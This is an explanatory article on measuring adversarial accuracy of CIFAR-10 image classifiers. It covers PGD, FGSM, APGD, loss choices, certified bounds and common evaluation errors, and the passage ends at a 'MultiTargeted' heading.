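# Measuring adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 with projected gradient descent, and why ensembles are easily misjudged

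## What does adversarial accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 measure?

Adversarial accuracy, or robust accuracy, is the share of test images that an image classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each image within a small fixed limit. Researchers use it to compare classifiers and training methods. The most widely reported version uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, and lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8/255 of its full range. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters an image in many small steps that push the classifier towards a mistake.

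Measuring ordinary accuracy takes a single pass through the test images, while measuring adversarial accuracy requires a search for an adversarial perturbation of each image. A poor search makes the classifier look more robust than it is, and evaluations of ensembles are especially prone to this error. An ensemble is a group of classifiers, called members, that work as one. It produces a single prediction through a combination rule, such as averaging the members' outputs, taking a majority vote or drawing one member at random.

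### Adversarial examples, the dataset and the classifier

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to force a machine learning system into an erroneous output. For images, this is usually a photograph with a change so small that a person would hardly notice it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, includes for reference a network that received only standard training. That network labels 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but 0.0% under attack.

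Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton drew CIFAR-10 from a larger collection of tiny images. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes that do not overlap: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. There are 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, with exactly 1,000 test images per class. Each test image therefore counts for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, and a classifier that gives every image the same label scores 10%. Each image has 1,024 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 values. Each value is one byte, a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing it by 255 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

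Given an image $x$, the classifier computes one score per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$, and predicts the class with the largest. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the cross-entropy loss measures how little probability the true class $y$ receives:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{z_j}}, \qquad L = -\ln p_y .$$

The loss is about 0.11 when the model gives the true class a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 when it gives it 0.1. Attackers work with the loss because most small changes to an image leave the predicted label the same, so the label doesn't show which direction to move in. The loss usually changes with every small change to the image, and its gradient, a list of 3,072 slopes, gives the direction in which to move each pixel value. However, the loss is only a proxy for the error. With ten classes, a loss below ln 2 (about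 0.69) guarantees a correct prediction, since the true class then has more than half of the probability, and a loss above ln 10 (about 2.30) guarantees a wrong one. Between those values, the prediction can be correct or wrong.

The test also specifies what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's architecture, weights and gradients, and to the workings of any defence. Carlini and colleagues base this on Kerckhoffs' principle, the security rule that a system should not rely on its design staying secret. They allow a defence to keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each prediction, as long as the attacker knows the distribution they come from. A model that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box attackers, who cannot look inside it, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

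### The budget

The limit on the attacker, the budget, applies to the largest single change. If $\delta$ is the list of 3,072 changes to an image, its l-infinity norm is

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| ,$$

and the attacker must keep this at or below $\varepsilon = 8/255$, or about 0.031. For one pixel value that means eight steps out of 255 in either direction. A red value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. A red value of 3 may go only from 0 to 11, because no image can hold a negative brightness.

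This is about 3% of the range, but the norm doesn't limit how many values change. All 3,072 may move by the full amount at once, each in its own direction. Even an attacker who keeps to whole numbers has 17 choices per value, so an image with no values near the ends of the scale has $17^{3072}$ permitted versions, roughly a 1 followed by 3,780 zeros, which is far too many to try. The ordinary (Euclidean) length of the largest permitted change is $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255$, or about 1.74. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, allows a length of 0.5 in its separate ranking for the Euclidean norm. Percentages from the two rankings are not directly comparable.

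The limit of 8/255 goes back to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on images that they attacked anew during training, changing each pixel value by at most 8, and then attacked the finished network under the same limit. It correctly labelled 87.3% of the unmodified test images and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD. Their instructions for *cifar10 challenge*, a public contest to attack their model, give the limit as 8.0 on a scale of 255. Croce and colleagues later chose 8/255 for their CIFAR-10 leaderboard because it was established in the literature and an image's true label should stay the same within it.

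The 8/255 budget is a convention about what counts as a small change, not the result of a calculation. Arithmetic does set an upper limit, as Mądry and colleagues point out. An attacker who can change each value by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any photograph into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could recognise. 8/255 is about a sixteenth of that limit. Some papers round it to 0.031, which is closer to 7.9/255 and makes the attack slightly weaker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses 0.031 in its example of a complete robustness claim, which specifies the accuracy, the norm, the budget and the attacker's full white-box access.

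Not everyone accepts the convention. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that changes of this size are unrealistically strong on CIFAR-10, because even simple detectors catch nearly all images altered by AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates from a small human study that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. The detection result only partly undermines adversarial accuracy as a predictor of security in practice, because AutoAttack doesn't try to evade detectors, and a white-box attacker who knew of one could try. Carlini and colleagues concede that limits of this kind match real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum test, because a model that fails it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions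 too.

### From single images to a percentage

For a classifier $f$ and $N$ test images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, adversarial accuracy is

$$A_\varepsilon(f) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_c f_c(x_i + \delta) = y_i\right],$$

where $f_c$ is the logit for class $c$ and $x_i + \delta$ must remain a valid image, with all values between 0 and 1. The term after the minimum equals 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum runs over every permitted change, so an image contributes 1 only if the classifier gets all of them right, and a single harmful change brings its contribution down to 0. The attacker may choose a different change for each image. No change at all is also permitted, so an image that the classifier mislabels from the start already counts as a failure, and adversarial accuracy can never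 exceed clean accuracy, the accuracy on untouched images. Mądry and colleagues work with a close relative of this quantity in training: the average over images of the highest loss that the attacker can reach.

Adversarial accuracy differs from a test with random noise because it takes the minimum over all permitted versions of an image. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. If such rare failures existed among the permitted versions of an image, adversarial accuracy would count the image as an error, while a test with random noise would almost surely pass it.

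Papers differ in which images they include when calculating adversarial accuracy. Carlini and colleagues observe that many authors call an image an adversarial example only if the classifier labelled the original correctly, which makes it natural to exclude the images it got wrong. If a classifier has a clean accuracy of 90% and labels 6,000 of the 10,000 test images correctly under attack, its adversarial accuracy is 60% over all images, or 66.7% over the 9,000 it labelled correctly before the attack.

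The second way of counting, over correctly labelled images alone, makes weak classifiers look more robust than they are. The classifier that always answers "frog" keeps every image it got right, so it scores 100% instead of 10%. The effect is milder in real models. The network at the top of the RobustBench leaderboard, which comes from the scaling-law study, has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and an adversarial accuracy of 73.71%. A network from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reaches 44.73% and 32.64%. Their adversarial accuracies are 41 points apart, but counted over correctly labelled images alone they become 78.7% and 73.0%, a gap of about 6 points. RobustBench divides by all images, as the formula above does. Multiplying a figure that uses the other denominator by the clean accuracy converts it, which is one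 more reason to report both clean and adversarial accuracy.

### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

Nobody can compute the minimum in the formula exactly for a large network. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Researchers therefore bound the true value from above and below.

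A successful attack proves that the classifier can be fooled on that image, since anyone can check that no value has moved by more than 8/255 and run the classifier once to see the wrong label. But an attack can also fail because the search missed an adversarial example, so the share of images still classified correctly after an attack is an upper bound on adversarial accuracy. How close this bound is to the true value depends on the attack. According to Croce and colleagues, too few steps or a badly chosen step size is enough to make a model appear more robust than it is.

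Proofs work from below, since a proof has to cover every permitted change at once. Interval bound propagation, one of the simplest methods, begins with the range that each pixel value may take and works out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each unit of the network could reach. If the true class still beats every other class at the output under the least favourable combination, no attack within the budget can succeed on that image. The share of images with such a proof is the certified accuracy, and

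$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; A_\varepsilon(f) \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

In papers that report error instead of accuracy, the bounds are reversed, so the error under PGD is a lower bound on the true adversarial error.

A failure to prove that an image is safe is inconclusive, as is a failed attack. Interval bounds ignore how units in different layers depend on one another, so the ranges are too wide and the method fails to certify some images that are in fact safe. Other methods also give loose bounds. Zhang and colleagues applied three methods to one small network that they had trained with interval bounds. Its certified accuracy at 8/255 was 26.66% with interval bounds, 17.32% with CROWN and 8.56% with the convex adversarial polytope, although the last two usually give tighter bounds. The network's true adversarial accuracy was at least 26.66%, whichever method was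 used.

The network with 32.64% on RobustBench is a rare case in which the two bounds almost meet. Zhang and colleagues trained it so that proofs would succeed as often as possible, and its certified accuracy is 32.24%. In numbers of test images:

| Outcome at 8/255 | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong without any attack | 5,527 |
| Right at first, wrong under AutoAttack | 1,209 |
| Survives AutoAttack, but has no proof | 40 |
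| Certified | 3,224 |

Only 40 images remain undecided, so the true adversarial accuracy lies between 32.24% and 32.64%. In their own paper, Zhang and colleagues attacked the same network with 200 steps of PGD, and it still classified 34.29% of the images correctly. That figure was therefore too high by between 1.65 and 2.05 percentage points.

Training the network to allow this precision left it mislabeling more than half of the untouched images. For networks without such training, certified accuracy is often far below the true adversarial accuracy, which is why Croce and colleagues rank models by attacks alone. The leaderboard gives no certified figure for its top network, so that network's 73.71% is an upper bound with no corresponding lower bound.

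An estimate is inflated if it is above the true adversarial accuracy and deflated if it is below. Even with correct code, an estimate can be inflated because the attack may miss adversarial examples that exist. A valid attack cannot succeed on an image that has no adversarial example, so a deflated estimate means there is a fault, such as an attack that exceeds the budget or changes the image so much that its true label changes. If two valid attacks on the same model and images leave accuracies of 60% and 50%, the lower figure is the better estimate, and the average is meaningless. Counting an image as misclassified if either attack succeeded on it gives a still better estimate, which may be below 50%.

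## How does a PGD attack work, step by step?

In projected gradient descent, the attacker searches for an adversarial example by increasing the loss in small steps. At each step, the attacker computes how the loss changes with each of the 3,072 pixel values, moves every value in the direction that raises the loss, and brings any value that has left the budget back within it. The method extends a simpler attack that takes only one step.

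### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which spends the whole budget at once:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

Here $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with the network's weights held fixed. The sign function replaces positive slopes with +1 and negative slopes with −1, so each pixel value goes up or down by 8/255, however steep its slope. The attack takes little compute because backpropagation, which also computes the gradients for training, gives all 3,072 slopes in one pass.

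Discarding the sizes of the slopes may look wasteful, but it is the best choice under the l-infinity norm. Write $g_i$ for the slope of pixel value $i$. For a small change $\delta$, the loss is approximately

$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i .$$

Since the norm limits each $\delta_i$ separately, the attacker can maximise each term of the sum independently. The term $g_i \delta_i$ can't exceed $\varepsilon |g_i|$, and it reaches that value when $\delta_i = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. Adding up the terms gives the largest possible increase:

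$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \sum_i g_i \delta_i = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| .$$

Under the l-infinity norm, even a pixel value with a tiny slope should move by the full 8/255, since moving it doesn't reduce how far the others can move. Under the Euclidean norm, all values share one limit, and the best step is proportional to the gradient. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes the sign step as the l-infinity case of a general rule, which is to take the steepest step under the norm that limits the perturbation.

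Goodfellow and colleagues tried FGSM on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.1. The network misclassified 87.15% of the attacked images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. Their preprocessing changed the scale of the pixel values, so their 0.1 is not comparable with 8/255.

### From one step to many

The derivation treats the loss as linear, but the slopes are exact only at the original image. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that networks are linear enough for this not to matter much. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption and found that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is markedly less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. A single large step can therefore end where many of the slopes have changed sign, or jump over an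 adversarial example.

The remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio called this the basic iterative method in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). They started at the original image, and at each step they changed every pixel value by 1 on the scale of 255 and clipped the result to the budget. For a budget of $\varepsilon$ on the same scale they took $\min(\varepsilon + 4,\ 1.25\,\varepsilon)$ steps, which makes ten steps for a budget of 8. They chose this rule by judgement, to let the image reach the edge of the budget without too much computation. On 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a much larger dataset, the basic iterative method fooled the network more often than FGSM for budgets below 48.

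FGSM can also overstate a network's accuracy under attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that a network trained on FGSM images was much more accurate on FGSM-attacked images than on clean ones. This must be an artefact, because true adversarial accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. The paper calls the effect label leaking. A single step that uses the true label alters images so simply and predictably that the network can learn to recognise the alteration. The effect disappeared under an iterated attack, and the paper advises against using FGSM with the true label to evaluate robustness. Mądry and colleagues likewise found that networks trained on FGSM images with a large budget had no robustness to PGD.

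### The min-max problem and the PGD update

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over images and their labels. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the permitted change with the highest loss for a fixed network. In the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights that keep this highest loss low on average. Adversarial training alternates between the two by training on freshly attacked images, as they did for their CIFAR-10 network. Measuring adversarial accuracy requires only the inner part, with the weights frozen.

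PGD is an approximate method for that inner part. With $x$ as the original image, $x^{(t)}$ as the image after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ as the step size, the update is

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big( x^{(t)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\big) \Big).$$

The attacker is climbing the loss, which amounts to descending its negative, hence the "descent" in the name. The projection $\Pi$ replaces an image by the nearest permitted one. Under the l-infinity norm each pixel value has its own permitted interval, so the projection reduces to clipping each value:

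$$\Pi(z)_i = \min\big\{ u_i, \, \max\{ l_i, z_i \} \big\}, \qquad l_i = \max(0, \, x_i - \varepsilon), \quad u_i = \min(1, \, x_i + \varepsilon).$$

These limits combine the budget with the range of valid pixel values, 0 to 1. Some programs clip to the budget and the pixel range separately. The order makes no difference, because the original value lies inside both intervals.

The limits are measured from the original image $x$ at every step. If a program measured them from the latest image instead, twenty steps of 2/255 could move a pixel value 40/255 from its original value, five times the budget, and the estimated adversarial accuracy would be too low. The dispute over *Ensemble everything everywhere*, an ensemble defence, involves a projection error that let images exceed the budget.

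Mądry and colleagues also changed the starting point from the original image, which Kurakin and colleagues had used, to a random point within the budget. The attacker shifts every pixel value by a random amount between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ and clips the result to the valid range. A network's loss surface has many separate peaks, and gradient steps lead to whichever one lies uphill from the start, so a new random start may lead to a different peak.

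The whole procedure for one image fits in a few lines:

```
function survives(model, x, y, eps, alpha, steps, runs):
    if model(x) ≠ y: return False          # wrong without any attack
    low  = max(0, x - eps)                 # limits around the ORIGINAL image
    high = min(1, x + eps)
    repeat runs times:
        z = clip(x + random_uniform(-eps, eps), low, high)
        repeat steps times:
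            g = gradient of loss(model, z, y) with respect to z
            z = clip(z + alpha * sign(g), low, high)
            if model(z) ≠ y: return False  # one success is enough
    return True
```

The measured adversarial accuracy is the share of test images for which the function returns True. As with two separate attacks, one success is enough to count an image as misclassified, so further runs can only lower the figure. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) follow the same rule in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* and point out that the search on an image can stop at the first mistake. Checking only the final image of each run would miss mistakes that a later step undoes.

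### A worked example with three inputs

Consider a linear classifier with two classes and three inputs. It computes the score

$$s(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3 - 0.85$$

and predicts the true class when the score is positive. For the input (0.50, 0.40, 0.60) the score is 1.00 − 0.40 + 0.30 − 0.85 = 0.05. This is the margin, the amount by which the score would have to fall before the label changes.

Raising the loss of the true class means lowering the score. The attacker therefore decreases the first and third inputs, which have positive weights, and increases the second, which has a negative one. In a linear model these directions are the same everywhere. A step of 2/255, about 0.0078, lowers the score by 0.0078 × (2 + 1 + 0.5), or about 0.0275. Starting from the original input, with no random shift, the attack runs as follows:

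| Step | Input | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.500, 0.400, 0.600) | 0.050 | right |
| 1 | (0.492, 0.408, 0.592) | 0.023 | right |
| 2 | (0.484, 0.416, 0.584) | −0.005 | wrong |
| 3 | (0.476, 0.424, 0.576) | −0.032 | wrong |
| 4 | (0.469, 0.431, 0.569) | −0.060 | wrong |

The label flips at step 2. At step 4 each input has moved by exactly 8/255, and a fifth step would change nothing, because the projection would undo it. The score has then fallen as far as the budget permits:

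$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \frac{8}{255} \times 3.5 \approx 0.110 .$$

If the attacker had moved the inputs in proportion to their weights, with the largest change equal to 8/255, the score would have fallen by only 0.082. FGSM would have reached the end point of the table in one step. Goodfellow and colleagues note that their method is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier of this kind. For such a model, the calculation also proves that no permitted change could have flipped the label if the margin had been above 0.110. Deep networks lack this guarantee because their slopes change as the input changes.

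The same formula explains why tiny changes to an image can lower the score so much. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that with $n$ inputs and an average absolute weight of $m$, the score can fall by $\varepsilon m n$, so the effect grows with the number of inputs even though the budget per input stays the same. With $m = 0.01$, the score can fall by about 0.001 for three inputs and by about 0.96 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

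Random noise changes the score much less because its contributions mostly cancel. If every weight has magnitude 0.01 and each input value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the score typically changes by $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.017. This is about 1/55 of the change an attacker achieves by moving each value by the same amount.

In a real network, the predicted label may change at any step or never. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded the step of the first mistake for 3,000 correctly classified images per network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images. These step counts separated the more robust networks from the less robust ones, while the average loss curves looked similar for adversarially trained networks whose measured accuracies differed substantially. The study covers a single small architecture, but it illustrates how a rising loss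 can be a poor guide to whether the label has changed.

### Untargeted and targeted attacks

The attack described so far is untargeted: it raises the loss of the true class and accepts any mistake. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a particular wrong class $t$ and lowers the loss for that class instead, so the sign in the update becomes negative:

$$x^{(t'+1)} = \Pi\Big( x^{(t')} - \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t')}, t)\big) \Big),$$

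where $t'$ now counts the steps. Kurakin and colleagues used this version with the class that the network considered least likely. ImageNet contains many similar classes, and an untargeted attack may do no more than turn one breed of sled dog into another. Their targeted attack produced mistakes such as a dog labelled as an airplane.

Attacking each of the nine wrong classes in turn can find mistakes that an untargeted attack misses, even though any mistake counts for adversarial accuracy and aiming at a single class is harder. Gowal and colleagues show why with an example that has one input and three classes. Moving the input left eventually makes the model choose one wrong class. Moving it right brings the other wrong class's score closer to the true class's, but never past it within the budget. An untargeted attack moves toward whichever wrong class is currently closest, so it fails if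 it starts in the right half. One random start therefore has a 50% chance of success and two have a 75% chance, while running one targeted attack for each wrong class always succeeds.

Gowal and colleagues prove that for every linear model, one targeted run per wrong class finds the best attack, whatever the starting points. Deep networks are only approximately linear within the budget, so the advantage of targeted runs has to be measured. Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted versions of one of their attacks on 24 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. The targeted version produced lower accuracy on all 24, by between 0.49 and 12.48 percentage points. It also used more computation, with nine target classes against five random starts, which may explain part of the difference.

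### How good are the maxima that PGD finds?

PGD is not guaranteed to find the highest loss within the budget, so Mądry and colleagues examined the peaks it does reach. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five test images from CIFAR-10 and five from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. This was true of both normally and adversarially trained networks, though the losses were much lower on the adversarially trained ones.

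The runs reached different peaks. These were about as far apart as random points within the budget would be, and the directions to them were nearly perpendicular. Along a straight line between two peaks, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

From this they conjectured that PGD is in practice a "universal" first-order attack, meaning that other attacks that use only the loss gradients won't find significantly higher peaks. They conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist where gradient methods rarely reach. Their argument resembles one from cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it.

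However, the loss is only a proxy for the error, so some peaks of similar loss may be adversarial examples and others not. The MNIST results in the same paper show this effect. With 40 steps, a network kept 93.2% accuracy against a single run and 90.4% against 20 runs. With 100 steps, the figures were 91.8% and 89.3%. Random restarts lowered accuracy by more than two points in both cases, even though the losses were closely clustered on the images examined.

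On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20 steps. Each PGD step was 2/255, so seven steps can move a pixel value by at most 14/255, which is less than the 16/255 from one edge of the budget to the other. Twenty steps can cover 40/255, enough to cross the budget and return. They reported that other settings did not lower the accuracy significantly.

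Later attacks on the network they released for their public contest lowered accuracy somewhat further. That network's clean accuracy is 87.14%, slightly below the 87.3% in the paper, so its results form a separate series. The first three rows below come from the results page of *cifar10 challenge* and the last two from Gowal and colleagues, who also tuned the step-size schedule and the loss.

| Attack on the released network | Gradients per image, at most | Accuracy |
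|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 55.55% |
| PGD, 20 steps, one start | 20 | 47.04% |
| PGD, 20 steps, ten starts | 200 | 45.21% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, 180 starts | 180,000 | 44.51% |
| Targeted PGD, 1,000 steps, 20 starts per wrong class | 180,000 | 44.05% |

Increasing the number of gradients from one to 20 lowered the accuracy by 8.5 points, and roughly 180,000 more lowered it by only another 2.5. Targeting each wrong class in turn then fooled the network on 46 more images with the same amount of computation. Twenty steps from a single start came within about three points of the best result, so the conjecture was a fair approximation for this network. It fails badly for networks whose gradients are uninformative, a problem known as gradient masking.

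The released network now ranks 79th of 99 entries on RobustBench, with 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, which combines gradient-based attacks with a search that uses no gradients. Croce and Hein report that this search alone left accuracy at 53.10%, so the lower figure depends almost entirely on the gradient-based attacks. Gowal and colleagues had already reached 44.03%, one fewer correctly classified test image, by combining targeted and untargeted PGD.

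## How much does the result depend on the attack's settings?

A PGD attack requires choosing the number of steps, the step size, the number of restarts and the loss function. A poor choice of any of them can make the attack miss the worst-case perturbation and inflate the measured accuracy. On adversarially trained networks, the loss function usually matters most. Changing it often moves the result by several percentage points, while going from a few dozen steps to a thousand may move it by a fraction of a point.

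### Steps and restarts

An attack with too few steps stops while the loss is still rising. Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025), in *MemLoss*, varied the number of steps and the number of random starts separately on one adversarially trained network at 8/255. Sorted by cost, their results are:

| Attack | Gradients per image, at most | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps, 1 start | 40 | 52.23% |
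| 200 steps, 1 start | 200 | 52.13% |
| 40 steps, 5 starts | 200 | 51.94% |
| 40 steps, 10 starts | 400 | 51.86% |
| 500 steps, 1 start | 500 | 52.10% |
| 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 51.82% |
| 1,000 steps, 1 start | 1,000 | 52.10% |

A 1,000-step run fooled the network on 13 more of the 10,000 test images than a 40-step run, and the last 500 steps added none. Twenty short runs from different starting points fooled it on 41 more images than one short run, and used less computation than the single long run. The extra starts help by reaching other peaks of the loss, but their gains also shrink quickly. The first four account for 29 of the 41 images.

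Mahdi and colleagues conclude from these small drops that the attack is close to its full strength. That holds for PGD with the loss they used, but other attacks lower accuracy further. In their main comparison, a network trained with the same method for 70 epochs instead of 50 had 52.97% accuracy after 40 PGD steps with five starts, and 49.79% under AutoAttack. Accuracy under PGD had levelled off about three points above the AutoAttack result.

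*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern in a comparison of eight training methods on one architecture. Raising the number of PGD steps from 10 to 50 lowered accuracy by 0.61 to 1.23 points, depending on the method. AutoAttack lowered it by another 3.77 to 6.77 points. For the method the paper proposes, accuracy was 61.87% after 10 PGD steps, 61.11% after 50, 56.59% under an attack based on the margin between logits, and 54.56% under AutoAttack.

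A weak attack can also rank methods in the wrong order, because the drop differs between them. CFA, one of the older methods in the comparison, scored higher than SGLR, another older method, after 10 steps (57.87% against 57.53%) but lower under AutoAttack (51.85% against 52.07%). Mahdi and colleagues report a larger reversal between two other methods, MART and TRADES. MART beat TRADES by 0.99 points under PGD with five starts but trailed it by 1.62 points under AutoAttack.

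### Step size

With the sign update, every pixel value moves by the full step however flat the loss has become, so the attack keeps overshooting a peak by up to one step and can't settle on it. Croce and Hein note that a fixed step size doesn't guarantee convergence even on convex problems, which have no misleading local peaks.

A step of 16/255, twice the budget, moves a pixel value from anywhere in its permitted interval to the edge or beyond, and the projection brings any value beyond the edge back to it. As long as no slope is zero, every step therefore ends at a corner of the permitted region. If the step is only 0.08/255, 20 steps move a pixel value by at most 1.6/255, a fifth of the budget.

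Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein designed to remove this choice, starts with the large step and shrinks it when progress stalls. It reviews the step size at checkpoints that depend only on the length of the run. In a run of 100 steps, these fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At a checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
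- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since.

After halving the step size, APGD resumes from the point with the highest loss so far. It takes three halvings to go from 16/255 to 2/255, the size that Mądry and colleagues used throughout, so APGD can't reach that size before iteration 57. The long opening phase lets it explore the full range of allowed perturbations, and the later checkpoints come closer together as it refines its best candidate. Each move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move, which keeps the early, large steps from changing direction too abruptly.

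With APGD, the user sets only the number of steps, and the attack adapts to it. With more steps, the loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD on 43 models, most of them for CIFAR-10. They ran PGD with three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD gave a lower accuracy than the best of these six versions on 32 of the 43 models. The exceptions were mainly models with gradient masking, on which the extreme step size of 16/255 worked best.

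### Three losses and the scale of the logits

PGD can climb any function that tends to rise as the classifier approaches a mistake. Write $z_y$ for the logit of the true class, and $z_{\pi_1} \ge z_{\pi_2} \ge z_{\pi_3} \ge \dots$ for all logits in decreasing order. Three common choices are cross-entropy (CE), the Carlini-Wagner margin loss (CW) and the difference-of-logits-ratio loss (DLR), which Croce and Hein introduced:

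$$\mathrm{CE} = -z_y + \ln \sum_{j} e^{z_j}, \qquad
\mathrm{CW} = -z_y + \max_{i \ne y} z_i, \qquad
\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}} .$$

CW and DLR are negative when the prediction is right and positive when it is wrong, so unlike cross-entropy they track the error directly. Adding the same number to all logits changes none of the three. Multiplying all logits by a positive factor $k$ doesn't change any prediction either, since their order stays the same, but it does change two of the losses. Suppose the true class has a logit of 4, two wrong classes have 3 and 1, and the other seven have 0:

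| Factor $k$ | CE | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | −1 | −1/3 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | −10 | −1/3 |
| 100 | about $4 \times 10^{-44}$ | −100 | −1/3 |

The gradient of cross-entropy shows why this matters for an attack:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i .$$

As $k$ grows, $p_y$ approaches 1 and all other probabilities approach 0, so every term shrinks towards zero. A small gradient alone would not weaken the attack, because the sign step ignores its size. But computers store numbers with limited precision, and at a factor of 100 the usual 32-bit format rounds $p_y$ to exactly 1. Once the computed gradient is exactly zero, its sign is zero too, and the attack stops changing the image.

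Rescaling the logits by a positive factor $k$ multiplies the CW loss and its gradient by $k$ without changing the gradient's signs, so PGD follows the same path unless $k$ is so extreme that rounding interferes. DLR divides one difference of logits by another, so the factor cancels. Its denominator also favours images on which the runner-up is close to the true class and the third class has a much lower logit, which directs the search towards a change of label.

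Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a network from *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (2019). On 1,000 test images, nearly all entries of its cross-entropy gradient were exactly zero, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made the same attack much more effective. On the full test set, the network's clean accuracy was 81.30%. APGD with cross-entropy reduced this to 79.67%, and targeted APGD with DLR reduced it to 41.16%. For one network from *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, accuracy under the same two attacks was 89.48% and 0.00%.

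These are extreme cases, but the loss also matters on average. Over their 43 models, the fixed-step version that most often gave the lowest accuracy used momentum and steps of a quarter of the budget. It compares with APGD as follows:

| Loss | PGD with this fixed step: mean accuracy | APGD: mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CE | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| CW | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

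Replacing the fixed step with APGD lowered mean accuracy by one to two points. Replacing cross-entropy with either the CW or the DLR loss lowered it by more than four. CW and DLR are close on average, but CW failed more badly on individual models, leaving accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did. CW never beat DLR by more than five points.

No single loss gives the strongest attack on every network. On Mahdi and colleagues' conventionally adversarially trained network, 40-step PGD with the CW loss reduced accuracy to 48.36%, slightly above the 48.17% reached by cross-entropy with five starts. On their MART network, CW gave the lower accuracy, 48.84% compared with 52.71% for cross-entropy.

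### MultiTargeted

The CW loss can also be written as a maximum over the wrong classes:

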